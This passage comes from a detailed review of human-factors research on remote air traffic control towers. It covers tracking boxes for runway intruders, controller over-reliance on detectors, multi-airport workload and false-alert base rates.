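Here k is the number of conditions, G is the number of controllers who noticed the aircraft in a condition, and L is the number of conditions in which a given controller noticed it. The four values of G are 0, 4, 4 and 4, so ΣG is 12 and ΣG² is 48. If the same four controllers noticed the aircraft every time they had boxes, each of them has an L of 3, ΣL is 12 and ΣL² is 36. Then:

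Q = 3 × (4 × 48 − 144) / (4 × 12 − 36) = 3 × 48 / 12 = 12.0

This matches the published figure. If different controllers had noticed the aircraft in different runs, Q would be below 12 because ΣL² would be smaller. So the same four controllers noticed it in all three conditions with boxes, and the same three never did.

The three conditions with boxes therefore don't count as three separate confirmations. A cautious test compares the run without boxes with only one of the runs with boxes. In that comparison, four controllers did better with boxes and none did worse. If boxes made no difference, each of those four changes would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline. The two-sided exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

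However, this test leaves out half of the runs. Each of the four controllers missed the aircraft once in four attempts, and all four misses happened in the run without boxes. If boxes made no difference and the order of the runs was random for each controller, the probability of all four misses falling in the same condition would be (1/4)³, or 0.016. This test is fairer because it uses all the data and does not assume that repeated runs by one person are independent. It does depend on the randomisation having worked well with only seven people.

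The same two calculations for the vehicle give 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25 and (1/4)² = 0.06. The boxes probably did help controllers notice the intruders, especially the aircraft, but the study is too small to show by how much. Four of seven controllers noticed the overflight, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 90% for the share of controllers who would notice it.

The same vehicle and aircraft intruded in every run, with only their timing changed, and the researchers debriefed controllers after each run, so controllers may have come to expect the intruders. If so, some of those who had the run without boxes late in the day should have been looking out for the aircraft. Yet nobody saw it without the boxes, which makes their benefit more credible. But two intruders every 45 minutes is far more than any real airport has, and a controller who hasn't had one for a year might respond differently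 to both the box and the intruder.

Three controllers each missed the overflight three times when it had a box around it. They may have taken it for one of the other aircraft. When 15 of 17 movements have a box, a controller can't tell from another box that the aircraft isn't supposed to be there. Unwanted boxes don't obviously explain the misses, because these controllers missed the overflight with few unwanted boxes as well as with many.

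### Workload, awareness and acceptance

The researchers also used questionnaires, and most showed no significant difference between the conditions. Every five minutes, controllers rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 5. Every nine minutes, they answered a question about the traffic, such as whether a certain flight was on their frequency, and the software recorded how quickly and correctly they answered. Neither measure changed significantly, and workload was low to moderate throughout. Controllers' ratings of their own awareness after each run rose slightly as the boxes got worse, from 4.48 out of 6 without boxes to 4.93 with the most unwanted ones, but this difference wasn't significant either.

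Jakobi and Meixner suspect that the measures weren't sensitive enough, because controllers who cope with a demanding scenario tend to conclude that their awareness was good. They also point out that an intruder nobody notices causes no extra work or worry. Once a box reveals the aircraft, controllers have to call it, warn others and wonder what else they have missed. A detection aid that works could therefore get worse ratings for workload and awareness than a display without boxes, which is a strong argument against judging such aids by questionnaire.

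Controllers rated the tracking as "helpful" more than 80% of the time in every condition. Each of the seven controllers rated it eight times per run as helpful, not of interest or disturbing, giving 56 ratings per condition. They never chose "disturbing" with the lowest number of unwanted boxes, but chose it once with the medium number and twice with the highest. Average scores on a longer acceptance questionnaire after each run went from 4.29 to 4.14 to 3.60 as unwanted boxes increased, but with seven people this apparent decline could be chance.

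Controllers were less unanimous about whether the number of unwanted boxes still let them work safely and efficiently. The researchers reported significant agreement only for the condition with few unwanted boxes. With seven people, their test gives a significant result only if all seven are on the same side, since a single dissenter raises the p-value from 0.016 to 0.125. So at least one controller in each of the other two conditions did not agree that the number was acceptable, though the average rating may still have been positive.

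Asked at the end of the day, all seven controllers gave the highest possible score to the statement that a well-performing tracking function would help them avoid or detect runway incursions. The statement is hard to disagree with because it assumes that the function performs well. They also wanted boxes around all aircraft and vehicles in their area of interest. They were divided on whether they needed to be able to switch the function off, with two against. They were also divided on whether they should be able to delete single boxes. Their dislikes included boxes that stayed around parked aircraft, boxes that moved jerkily, and aircraft without a box.

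All seven controllers agreed that a missing box around an aircraft in their area of interest reduces their awareness, with an average rating of 4.57 out of 6. This is the closest the study comes to evidence of reliance. Aircraft never have boxes in a tower without tracking, so a missing box can only reduce awareness if controllers have begun to expect boxes and take their absence to mean something. But the controllers were giving their opinion of a general statement, which doesn't show that any of them overlooked an aircraft for this reason.

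### Over-reliance was a concern but not a measurement

Jakobi and Meixner knew about the risk. In the slides for their 2018 talk, the cell for correct boxes has the notes "overtrust?" and "learnt carelessness". The experiment could not test for either, because the simulated detector had an 88% hit rate in every run with boxes and always put a box on both intruders, whose appearances were the two most important events.

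To find over-reliance, the researchers would have needed an intruder without a box in a run with tracking on. They could then have compared how many controllers noticed it in that run and in the run without tracking. If fewer noticed it with tracking on, the boxes would have drawn attention away from the rest of the picture.

Two ordinary aircraft had no boxes, which gave 42 such cases across seven controllers and three runs. Few of these aircraft would have gone unnoticed, because all pilots except the intruder's were in radio contact with the controllers. The researchers could still have checked whether controllers looked at them later or less often than at the same aircraft in other runs, but they report no such measure.

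Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm over-reliance might do. Suppose that controllers with boxes stop looking for vehicles without one, so that they notice every boxed vehicle and no others. With a hit rate of 88%, they would notice 88% of runway crossings, compared with the 57% (four of seven) that controllers noticed unaided, so even total over-reliance would be better than having no boxes. The boxes would do net harm only if the hit rate fell below 57%, which is conceivable in heavy rain or fog. Nobody noticed the overflying aircraft unaided, so over-reliance could not have made its detection worse.

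That calculation depends heavily on the 57% figure, which comes from seven people and one simulated vehicle. If controllers would see 95% of vehicles unaided, as in the earlier example, total over-reliance would leave them worse off than they would be with no detector.

### Should airports accept more unwanted boxes?

Jakobi and Meixner recommend raising the hit rate from 88% to nearly 100%, even if this brings more unwanted boxes. They reason that controllers minded missing boxes but could disregard unwanted ones. They compare the boxes to surface movement radar, which also picks up light masts, snow banks and flocks of birds. Controllers use the radar to confirm what they see or what pilots report, not to direct traffic, and they learn to ignore the clutter.

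The first half of the argument is plausible but untested. No controller in the study used a detector with a hit rate of 95% or 99%, so the study didn't measure how much the extra hits would help. It measured the benefit for detecting intruders by comparing a detector that always boxed them with no detector at all.

The second half has a more serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. Controllers told them that the unwanted boxes were easy to recognise because many were large and empty, stood still, or appeared on buildings and grass. A box moving along the final approach with the size and speed of a real aircraft would be much harder to dismiss, but the project lacked the resources to simulate such boxes. Real detectors do make convincing errors. In Houston, for example, a track jumped from a hidden aircraft to the one in front of it. The study therefore shows that controllers tolerate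 obvious mistakes for 45 minutes at a time, but provides little evidence of how they respond to mistakes that look like traffic.

The simulation also doesn't show what happens after months of use. Learning to ignore clutter is useful as long as the clutter looks different from real targets. If brief boxes near the runway are almost always wrong, controllers may learn to ignore them, including the one around a person who is visible only for a moment between two parked vehicles. No controller used the simulated detector long enough to form such a habit.

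The recommendation is still reasonable for boxes, provided that the additional false ones are brief and mostly away from the runway. Extending it to alerts would be unsafe because the simulation had no alerts. Jakobi and Meixner doubt that anyone can set a single numerical limit for unwanted boxes, because their location, duration, size and movement all matter. They want each airport to tune its system with its own controllers. EUROCAE's 2018 standard takes the same approach.

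### Other trials with tracking

The chapter in Fürstenau's book summarises several earlier remote tower trials. In the European project Advanced Remote Tower, controllers in shadow mode watched an airfield 100 kilometres away with tracking information on the screen. They complained about jumping tracks, but most liked the function. In a later SESAR trial, also in shadow mode, the average acceptance score was 4.03 out of 5, and ratings of trust and awareness were also above the middle of the scale.

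Controllers in another SESAR trial hardly used the tracking. The simulation gave them 30 movements an hour, either at one airport or spread over two, and those with two airports worked both with and without tracking. They described it as nice to have. The researchers attributed this to the heavy traffic, which kept controllers looking down at their flight strips and other displays. A controller who is too busy to look at the panorama can't become over-reliant on its boxes, but won't benefit from them either, and will see a box around an intruder only by luck.

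Papenfuss and Möhlenbrink got a more favourable result with twelve controllers in a simulated remote tower. They recorded where the controllers looked and found that the tracking boxes significantly reduced the time spent looking down. The controllers found the boxes helpful, particularly in critical situations. Looking up more is one of the benefits that EASA hopes for, but controllers could spend the extra time following boxes from one aircraft to the next while neglecting the empty runway. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to separate glances at boxed objects from glances at the rest of the picture.

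### Erfurt: what controllers could see on video

A DLR trial at Erfurt-Weimar Airport in July 2012 measured how well controllers see real aircraft on video without tracking boxes. Eight controllers from DFS, the German air navigation service provider, took part in pairs (Friedrich and Möhlenbrink, 2013, *Which data provide the best insight?*). One in each pair sat in the ordinary tower and the other in front of a video panorama with a zoom camera. After about 140 minutes they swapped places for a second run. Another controller was in charge of the real traffic.

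A DLR research aircraft, a twin-engined Dornier 228, flew circuits around the airport and either performed or omitted certain manoeuvres. Experimenters asked both controllers the same question at the same moment, such as whether the landing gear was down, so changes in weather, light and other traffic affected both workplaces equally. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Question | Tower | Video |
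|---|---|---|
| Did the aircraft briefly descend by about 300 feet? | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Were the landing lights on? | 83.3% | 44.3% |
| Was the landing gear down? | 94.3% | 94.5% |

Only the difference for landing lights was statistically significant, but it was very large. Controllers watching on video did no better than guessing, which would get about half the answers right because each question had two possible answers. They complained that the question contained a confusing double negative and that the lights were hard to see on this aircraft. But the controllers in the tower had the same question and the same aircraft, so these problems don't explain the gap.

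Friedrich and Möhlenbrink still counted the safety criterion as met, because two of the three manoeuvres showed no significant difference. This is too generous, because finding no significant difference among eight people doesn't show that the workplaces are equally good, and passing on landing gear doesn't make up for failing on landing lights.

The trial also included small stationary targets, each a circle or a cross 60 centimetres across on a white board. At 250, 500 and 1,000 metres, controllers in the tower identified all 23 targets for which results exist. Controllers on video identified 21 of 24, and two of their three errors were at 1,000 metres. The panorama alone was too coarse to show the shape at any of these distances, and controllers on video had used the zoom camera for every correct answer. Controllers in the tower could often identify the shape with the naked eye at short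 range.

These results look much better than those from Braunschweig, where nobody noticed an aircraft that had no box. The main reason is probably that the experimenter's questions told the Erfurt controllers what to look for and when, and they could then point the zoom camera at it. Controllers get no such prompt when an unannounced aircraft crosses the airspace, so results from prompted questions greatly overstate how well they notice intruders. The results also suggest that a box is most useful as a cue for where to point the zoom camera.

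Controllers rated working on video worse than their performance would suggest. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave an average of only 2.25 to the statement that they could handle traffic on video at least as safely as from the tower. They criticised the picture quality and the unsteady zoom camera, and they couldn't see the circuit south of the airport at all. At Braunschweig, controllers were, if anything, overconfident, since they felt sure of their awareness in a run where all of them had missed an aircraft.

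### Decision errors and unanswered questions

The percentages from Erfurt include only questions that both controllers answered. This probably flatters the video, since a controller is more likely to stay silent when the picture is poor. Suppose that out of 100 questions the tower controller answers 95 and the video controller 75, and that each gets 82% of those answers right. The two look equally good, but if silence counts as a failure, the scores are 78% and 62%. (These numbers are invented to show the effect.)

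According to Friedrich and Möhlenbrink, Fürstenau and his co-workers reanalysed the Erfurt answers and included the unanswered questions. They used signal detection theory, which compares how often someone reports an event that occurred with how often they report one that did not. A controller who always answers that the gear is down reports this equally often whether it is down or up, so he scores zero for telling the two apart, even though half his answers are right if both are equally common. Distinguishing between the two kinds of error is essential for safety because wrongly believing that the gear is down can lead to a crash, while wrongly believing that it is up leads to a radio call or an unnecessary go-around.

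Fürstenau and Stephen Ellis of NASA applied the same theory to another judgement on video. Thirteen German tower controllers watched simulated landings of an Airbus A319 and predicted whether the aircraft would stop before the end of the runway. One group saw the landings at 6 frames per second, one at 12 and one at 24. At low frame rates, controllers were too ready to predict an overrun, apparently because the aircraft seemed to be moving faster than it was. The researchers estimate that 35 to 40 frames per second would be needed to minimise errors, though one of their methods gives a figure above 40. They extrapolated these figures from rates of 24 or below, with only four or five controllers in each group.

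Tracking boxes would not solve this problem. A box shows where the aircraft is, but the controller still has to judge from the aircraft's motion whether it will stop in time. A box that jitters or lags behind the aircraft may make that judgement harder.

### Recent work

More recent trials have added little evidence about missed objects. In the 2026 trial at Braunschweig by Jakobi and colleagues, participants gave labels based on ADS-B an average score of 89 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which is excellent, but the trial included no intruders for them to find.

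FFG's *SAFER*, an entry in the Austrian research funding agency's project database, describes a project that ran from November 2022 to October 2025 to develop an assistant for remote towers. The assistant was meant to use AI to detect and track objects, and to combine data from several sensors. The entry's keywords include "safety net", the aviation term for a function that warns controllers of imminent danger. Controllers using such a function would have to deal with alerts as well as tracking boxes.

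## Do controllers miss what the detector misses?

The DLR simulation did not settle whether controllers with a detector miss unmarked intruders they would have found without it. The experiments that test this used other tasks, such as watching gauges or a radar display, and some of these resemble tower work more than others.

### How over-reliance could arise

A controller can look closely at only one part of the panorama at a time, and must also attend to the flight strips, radar display and radio. If the detector has always drawn a box when something was on the runway, it is easy at busy moments to cut back on checking the stretches without boxes. A slow sweep along the runway may shrink to a glance at each end without the controller deciding to change it.

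Boxes can also pull attention away from the rest of the picture. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American expert review of automation, classes highlighting as a form of filtering, which at its strongest hides less relevant items. In *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) asked military personnel to search terrain for camouflaged targets, some of which the display cued. The cues helped them find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected, higher-priority targets. This task is closer to tower work than most laboratory tasks are, since people were searching a wide scene for small objects. But they weren't controllers, and they knew that there were targets to find.

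Rarity also makes intruders harder for controllers to catch. The National Research Council lists detecting unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' weaknesses, along with a tendency to perceive what they expect. A good detector makes the events that controllers must catch alone even rarer. Suppose an airport has ten intruders a year and ten controllers who take turns, and the detector marks 88% of intruders. An unmarked intruder then appears about once every ten months, and each controller is on duty for one about once every eight years.

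Controllers with a false impression of the detector correct it only slowly through experience. A detector that misses 14% of intruders still has about a 5% chance of marking 20 in a row (0.86^20), so a controller who has seen it mark 20 out of 20 can't rule out a miss rate that high. Controllers also won't learn of a miss if they overlook the intruder too and nothing comes of it, so the detector will tend to look better to them than it is.

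### Missed faults on a row of gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that this kind of trust affects performance. Forty people used a simple PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

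*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described such an experiment in detail, in which 24 adults monitored four gauges with moving pointers. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its scale. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. A green light above a faulty gauge is much like a detector drawing no box around a van on the runway.

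For one group, the software's hit rate stayed constant, at 87.5% for half of them and 56.25% for the other half. For the second group, it switched between these two values every ten minutes, so both groups had the same average, about 72%. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the software wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

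The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In each of the remaining 11 blocks, the group whose software had a changing hit rate caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. After the fourth block, it was catching more than 80% of them, while the detection rate of the group with the constant hit rate stayed low. When the software stopped detecting anything for the last 20 minutes, the constant-rate group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group. Both groups had been similarly good at finding faults by hand before the software took over, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the result.

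In the 1993 experiments, the effect appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they were very efficient at finding the faults the automation missed, whether or not its hit rate varied. This suggests that people miss these faults more because of competing work than because of trust alone.

The experiment has much in common with a remote tower. The software failed silently, participants had other work, and the higher hit rate was almost the same as the 88% in the DLR simulation. But four gauges are much easier to check than a 200-degree panorama, and even the participants with the better software had to catch 12 faults an hour that it missed. Failures that come years apart should be harder to stay alert for. Controllers also have far more training than the participants, who had practised for ten minutes, but that may not protect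 them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Rain and fog can severely reduce a tower detector's hit rate, but these changes may not keep controllers as alert as the group with the changing hit rate. That group met a change every ten minutes, while an airport can have weeks of clear weather. Controllers could easily come to rely on the detector during those weeks and keep relying on it when fog returns.

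### Conflict aids and target trackers

Evidence from other air traffic control supports the same conclusion. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with and without an aid for finding aircraft on conflicting paths. In the simulation, pilots had much more freedom to choose their own routes. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without the aid than with it.

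This is the comparison the DLR simulation lacked, and it involved professionals doing their own job. But finding a conflict on a radar display means working out where two visible aircraft will be in a few minutes, whereas in a tower the difficulty is often seeing the object at all. The result also rests on a particular conflict, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be across many different failures.

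Sethumadhavan trained 72 people, none of them professional controllers, to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. According to General Aviation News (2009), those with more automation were less able to detect collisions when the automation failed. Such a general failure is easier to recognise than a single missing box, because it affects everything the system does.

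*Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998) describes experiments by a Canadian defence laboratory on software that follows targets, which is closer to what a tower detector does. Participants had to keep the positions of several targets up to date on a tactical display as new signals arrived, some of them spurious. They could update each target manually or leave it to an automatic tracker.

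When there were many targets, most participants kept assigning them to the tracker no matter how reliable it was. With fewer targets, some participants who had started with the less reliable version used the tracker less. People under heavy load may therefore rely on an aid because they need it rather than because they trust it. When the tracker was reliable, some participants failed to recognise its errors even though they had feedback and enough time to correct them.

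That tracker made its failures more visible than a tower detector does. If it couldn't match a target with a new signal, it marked the target with an X and returned the leftover signal to the user's own list. Participants therefore had a visible prompt to step in, whereas a tower detector that misses a van gives none. They had no such prompt when the tracker matched a target with the wrong signal, an error that resembles the swapped tracks in the Houston video.

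### When looking less is reasonable

Controllers may be right to check unmarked areas less often when a detector marks most intruders. Those checks will rarely find anything, and controllers may use the time better by reading back a clearance or watching an aircraft land. A fair test for over-reliance therefore compares what controllers do with the best they could do in the time available.

A simple model gives an idea of how much less looking a detector could justify. Suppose that a controller checks the runway every t seconds, that each check takes attention worth c away from other work, and that r intruders per second appear on average. The detector marks a share h of them, which the controller notices immediately. An unmarked one stays unnoticed until the next check, on average t/2 seconds later, and does harm d for every second. The cost per second is then:

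Cost = c / t + r × (1 − h) × d × t / 2

This is lowest when:

t = √(2c / (r × (1 − h) × d))

The best interval is therefore proportional to 1/√(1 − h). With a hit rate h of 88%, it is 2.9 times as long as without a detector, so a controller who was right to check every 20 seconds should check about once a minute. With a hit rate of 99%, it is ten times as long, or more than three minutes. A controller who stops checking altogether is over-reliant at any hit rate below 100%.

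Among other simplifications, the model assumes that one look always finds the intruder and that the controller knows the hit rate, which is unlikely in practice. It also doesn't apply to the runway check before a landing clearance, which comes at a fixed moment. That check takes a few seconds and guards against a collision, so it is worth making even if the detector has probably marked anything on the runway.

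Two of the 1992 results suggest that participants in the gauge experiment relied on the software more than was sensible. They had some reason to rely on it, since the researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, and for some of them the software caught 14 faults out of 16. But the group with the changing hit rate caught many more of the faults the software missed without doing significantly worse at steering or fuel management, so the other group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at those tasks. And among people with a constant hit rate, those whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes caught no larger a share of them than those whose software missed two. If they had been matching their checks to the hit rate, the people with the less reliable software should have checked more often and caught more.

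Neither result is conclusive. If the groups were of equal size, only six participants worked with each of the two constant hit rates, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between them, or small losses in steering or fuel management. I still expect controllers to err in the same direction, because they also have to guess a hit rate that they rarely get to test.

### Does the detector still help overall?

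Even an over-reliant controller may notice more intruders with a detector than without one. Let h be the detector's hit rate for intruders, b the controller's chance of noticing an intruder that has a box, and u the chance of noticing one that doesn't. The chance of noticing an intruder is then:

P = h × b + (1 − h) × u

If the controller would notice a share a of intruders without any detector, the detector does net harm when P is less than a, which happens when:

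u < (a − h × b) / (1 − h)

Suppose the detector's hit rate is 0.88 and the controller notices every box (b = 1). If the controller would notice 95% of intruders alone, the detector helps as long as they still find at least (0.95 − 0.88) / 0.12, or 58%, of the unmarked intruders. If they would notice only 57% alone, the detector helps even if they find no unmarked intruders (u = 0).

These inputs are illustrative. The 88% and 57% come from the DLR simulation, and the 95% is invented. The table holds the 95% fixed and shows how the limit on u changes with the hit rate and the share of boxes the controller notices.

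| Hit rate for intruders | Lowest acceptable u if controllers notice every box | Lowest acceptable u if they notice 98% of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 88% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.38 |

The upper rows may be the realistic ones, because people, animals and stationary vehicles are harder for software to detect than the moving airliners in the Houston video. An airport that uses its hit rate for ordinary traffic in the formula will probably overestimate the benefit.

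Overlooking even a few boxes also means a controller has to find many more of the unmarked intruders to break even. At a hit rate of 88%, a controller who notices every box has to find 58% of them, but one who notices 98% of the boxes has to find 73%. In the DLR simulation, three of the seven controllers never noticed the overflying aircraft even when it had a box.

Intruders that the detector misses are also likely to be harder for the controller to see, because haze or distance can obscure them for both. Suppose a controller who notices 95% of intruders without the detector would find 97% of those it marks but only 80% of those it misses. Without any over-reliance, P is then 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.80, or 97.6%. The limit on u is still 0.58, but u now starts at 0.80 instead of 0.95, so a smaller drop in scanning cancels the benefit.

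A better detector could even make the result slightly worse. If the hit rate rises from 88% to 95% and the same controller responds by no longer looking at unmarked areas, P falls from 97.6% to 95%. The loss is small because few intruders now lack a box. When the hit rate is high, over-reliance can cancel the gain from a better detector but can't push P much below its earlier value, provided that the hit rate stays high in bad weather.

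Nobody has measured u in a remote tower, but the National Research Council describes a way of working without a measured value. In nuclear safety, Hall and colleagues repeated the calculation for a range of assumed human error rates, which showed where human error made a large difference. The same method suggests that over-reliance in towers matters most where controllers see well unaided and the detector is mediocre, such as for vehicles on a short runway close to the cameras.

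### Controlling several airports at once

In the gauge experiments, people over-relied on the automation only when they had competing tasks. Plans for one controller to handle several airports at once are therefore a particular concern, because they add competing tasks and make a detector more attractive.

Li, Kearney and colleagues (2018), in *How Much is too Much on Monitoring Tasks*, recorded controllers' eye movements in 32 live exercises. One controller at a time handled traffic at both Shannon and Cork from a centre in Dublin, while colleagues stood ready in the ordinary towers. Depending on the exercise, the controller handled only ground traffic, only the runway and air traffic, or everything. The table shows the average number of fixations per minute. A fixation is a look in one direction that lasts more than a tenth of a second.

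| Task at both airports | Camera view | Flight strips |
|---|---|---|
| Ground traffic | 64.9 | 17.1 |
| Runway and air traffic | 38.8 | 43.4 |
| Everything | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Controllers who handled everything looked at the camera view less than half as often as those who handled only ground traffic. Each fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds on average, so the first group spent roughly eight seconds of each minute looking at the camera view, split between two airports, compared with about 20 seconds for ground traffic alone. If a controller spends most of those eight seconds on aircraft taking off or landing, very little time remains for a runway that appears empty.

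Every exercise involved two airports and the comparison is between tasks, so the figures don't measure the effect of adding a second airport. The exercises also included too few aircraft activities to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a single controller can do this work without compromising safety. The staff in the ordinary towers never had to step in, but there were only a little over 500 activities, and if nothing goes wrong in 500 cases, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as 0.6%.

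In *Human Performance Assessment of a Single Air Traffic Controller*, Kearney, Li and colleagues (2020) asked five controllers to rate their workload when handling the same two airports remotely and when working in an ordinary tower. On a scale from 0 to 100, effort averaged 84 with two airports and 35 in the ordinary tower, time pressure 74 and 34, and frustration 71 and 22. Mental demand rose much less, from 38 to 47. The significance tests treat 30 ratings from five people as independent, so they overstate the certainty, but the gaps in effort and time pressure are too large to dismiss.

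The same controllers also broke down a landing at Shannon and a simultaneous departure from Cork into 51 steps, which had to fit into 262 seconds, or about five seconds per step. They then judged how likely and how serious various errors would be at each step. Only two errors scored high enough to count as a safety concern: an incomplete scan of the runway, which got the maximum score, and a scan without proper attention. These scores are opinions about possible errors, and nobody counted real ones. But the runway check is where a detector could help most, and also where a controller short of time would be most tempted to rely on the detector's boxes instead of scanning carefully.

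*Impact of Simultaneous Movements on the Perception of Safety* (Hagl, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) describes a DLR simulation that tested control of three airports at once with six Lithuanian controllers. The controllers handled 24 aircraft movements an hour in good weather, with labels on aircraft and vehicles. Their workload ratings rose from 1.5 out of 5 with two simultaneous movements to 2.6 with five, still below "high". A colleague watching each run never rated a situation as unsafe. Yet in the debriefing, the controllers said they wouldn't feel comfortable handling this traffic alone at three real airports. Perhaps they were thinking of bad weather and emergencies, which the simulation didn't include.

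Software could also take over some of the work at the second airport. In *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues tested this idea with five Swedish controllers. Each controller handled traffic at one airport while an assistant, secretly operated by a researcher, talked a single aircraft down at the other. In one scenario, the assistant reported that sensors had found something on the runway and sent the aircraft into a holding pattern. The controllers could take over at any time, but all of them let the assistant handle the approach up to the final landing clearance.

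This was reasonable, as the assistant made no mistakes. A scenario in which it failed to notice an object on the runway would have shown whether the controllers still checked for themselves. The researchers also recorded eye movements, but didn't analyse them for this study, which relied on interviews. The controllers interviewed showed little interest in the many graphs and data on the assistant's display and wanted above all to predict what it would do.

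These four studies show that handling several airports raises controllers' workload and leaves them less time for the camera view. The gauge experiments found over-reliance under these conditions. Controllers in remote towers may over-rely on a detector too, but that is still a guess, because none of the four studies measured whether they relied on one.

The formula shows how an airport operator could overlook the problem. Suppose that a controller with one airport notices 95% of intruders unaided, and that a second airport reduces this to 80%. The operator adds a detector that marks 88%. The controller notices every box but, being busy, only 30% of the unmarked intruders, which makes P 91.6%. A trial with two airports would find that the detector raised the share from 80% to 91.6% and call it a success. But the controller would still notice fewer intruders than with one airport and no detector.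 (Apart from the 88%, these numbers are invented.)

### The controllers' federation

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has opposed the control of several airports at the same time since 2014. The main reason, set out in its technical committee's paper *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025), is divided attention. A controller who is looking at another airport may notice a problem with a landing aircraft late or not at all. Small aircraft flying by sight make problems harder to notice, because they are difficult to find on camera and join the circuit from varying directions.

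Radio is another concern. If the controller keeps a separate frequency for each airport, a call may go unheard or go out on the wrong one. Controllers did select a wrong frequency in two of the 32 Irish exercises, then corrected it. If the frequencies are linked, pilots hear instructions meant for another airport, which may have a runway with the same number. IFATCA also points to a SESAR trial in which controllers handed an airport over to a colleague when they became too busy. The handover raised the workload for a few minutes, and the change of display caused confusion.

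The committee also cites laboratory research finding that people can attentively track only about four moving objects. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because controllers have flight strips and labels and know roughly what each aircraft will do next, so they don't have to keep every aircraft in view or in memory. The six controllers in the DLR simulation handled up to six movements at once without rating their workload as excessive. The limit is more relevant to intruders, which have no strip or label.

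IFATCA represents controllers, whose jobs the concept could cut, and savings are a large part of the concept's appeal, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. A consultancy report quoted in the paper found that remote towers reach their full savings only if controllers serve several airports at once. The committee's most serious criticism is that it could not find the documents behind EASA's 2017 statement that there was already enough information to support safe introduction.

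The federation's position has softened somewhat. Its older policy said that controllers should not be required to serve more than one airport at a time. The committee proposed dropping this, partly because members feared that a flat refusal would exclude them from discussions about how to introduce the concept. The draft for the 2025 conference says instead that IFATCA "currently does not support" simultaneous service because too little is known about the hazards. The paper warns mainly that detection aids and other overlays could cause information overload. It notes that suppliers offer automation and AI to relieve the extra workload, but doesn't discuss what happens when a busy controller depends on these tools and they miss something.

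## Do false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones?

None of the remote tower trials described so far tested whether false alerts cause alarm fatigue. The evidence on alerts comes from radar control, laboratories and accidents at ordinary airports.

### How often would an alert be true?

Suppose an airport is open for 5,000 hours a year and has four runway intrusions in that time. The alert function sounds whenever the detector marks an intruder, and the detector marks 88% of them, so controllers get 4 × 0.88 = 3.52 true alerts a year. (Apart from the 88%, which the DLR simulation used, these numbers are invented.) If the function also sounds falsely once an hour, controllers get 5,000 false alerts as well, and the share of true alerts is:

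3.52 / (3.52 + 5,000) = 0.0007, or 0.07%

With one false alert a week, there are only 52 a year:

3.52 / (3.52 + 52) = 0.063, or about 6%

Even after false alerts are cut by almost 99%, about 15 remain for every true one. A better hit rate would hardly help, because if the detector marked all four intruders, the share of alerts that are true would rise only from 6.3% to 7.1%. For half of the alerts to be true, the function could give a false alert only about once every 15 weeks.

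Boxes around ordinary traffic don't have this problem. With 50,000 aircraft movements a year at the same airport, the detector would draw 44,000 correct boxes and 5,000 false ones, so about 90% would be correct. The number of false marks is the same as in the hourly example, and only the base rate differs.

The share of true alerts doesn't predict alarm fatigue by itself, because the number of alerts matters too. If ten controllers divide the hours equally, each hears 500 false alerts a year in the first case and about five in the second. Five false alerts a year are unlikely to cause fatigue, even though 94% of all alerts are false.

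Even if only a small share of alerts are true, it isn't sensible to ignore them. If a controller needs five seconds to check the runway with the zoom camera, 5,000 checks a year take about seven hours and turn up three or four intruders, which is worth the time. Telling a landing aircraft to go around after every alert, without checking, would be unworkable at one false alert an hour. The share of true alerts therefore matters most when an alert comes so late that the controller must decide whether to trust it without checking.

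### Three kinds of unhelpful alert

An alert is false if the danger it signals doesn't exist, for example because the software has mistaken a patch of rain for a vehicle. A true alert may need no action, as when a snowplough has permission to be on the runway and the next aircraft is still several minutes away. Or the controller may already know about the danger and be telling the aircraft to go around when the alert sounds.

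PilotsCafe's *Safety Logic System Alerts* reproduces the American definitions for airport surface alerts, which make a similar distinction. A "false alert" is caused by a false radar target, and a "nuisance alert" by a known situation that isn't considered unsafe. Researchers often use "nuisance alert" more loosely for all three kinds, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

Each kind of alert could weaken responses differently. Controllers learn from false alerts that an alert is poor evidence of danger, so they may finish another task before looking. Alerts that need no action may do harm that is harder to notice, because dismissing them is correct. A controller who has rightly dismissed fifty snowplough alerts may dismiss the next one without noticing that this vehicle has no permission. Alerts about known dangers damage trust less, since they confirm the controller's judgment,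 but they interrupt at a bad moment and can delay or garble the instruction that would resolve the danger.

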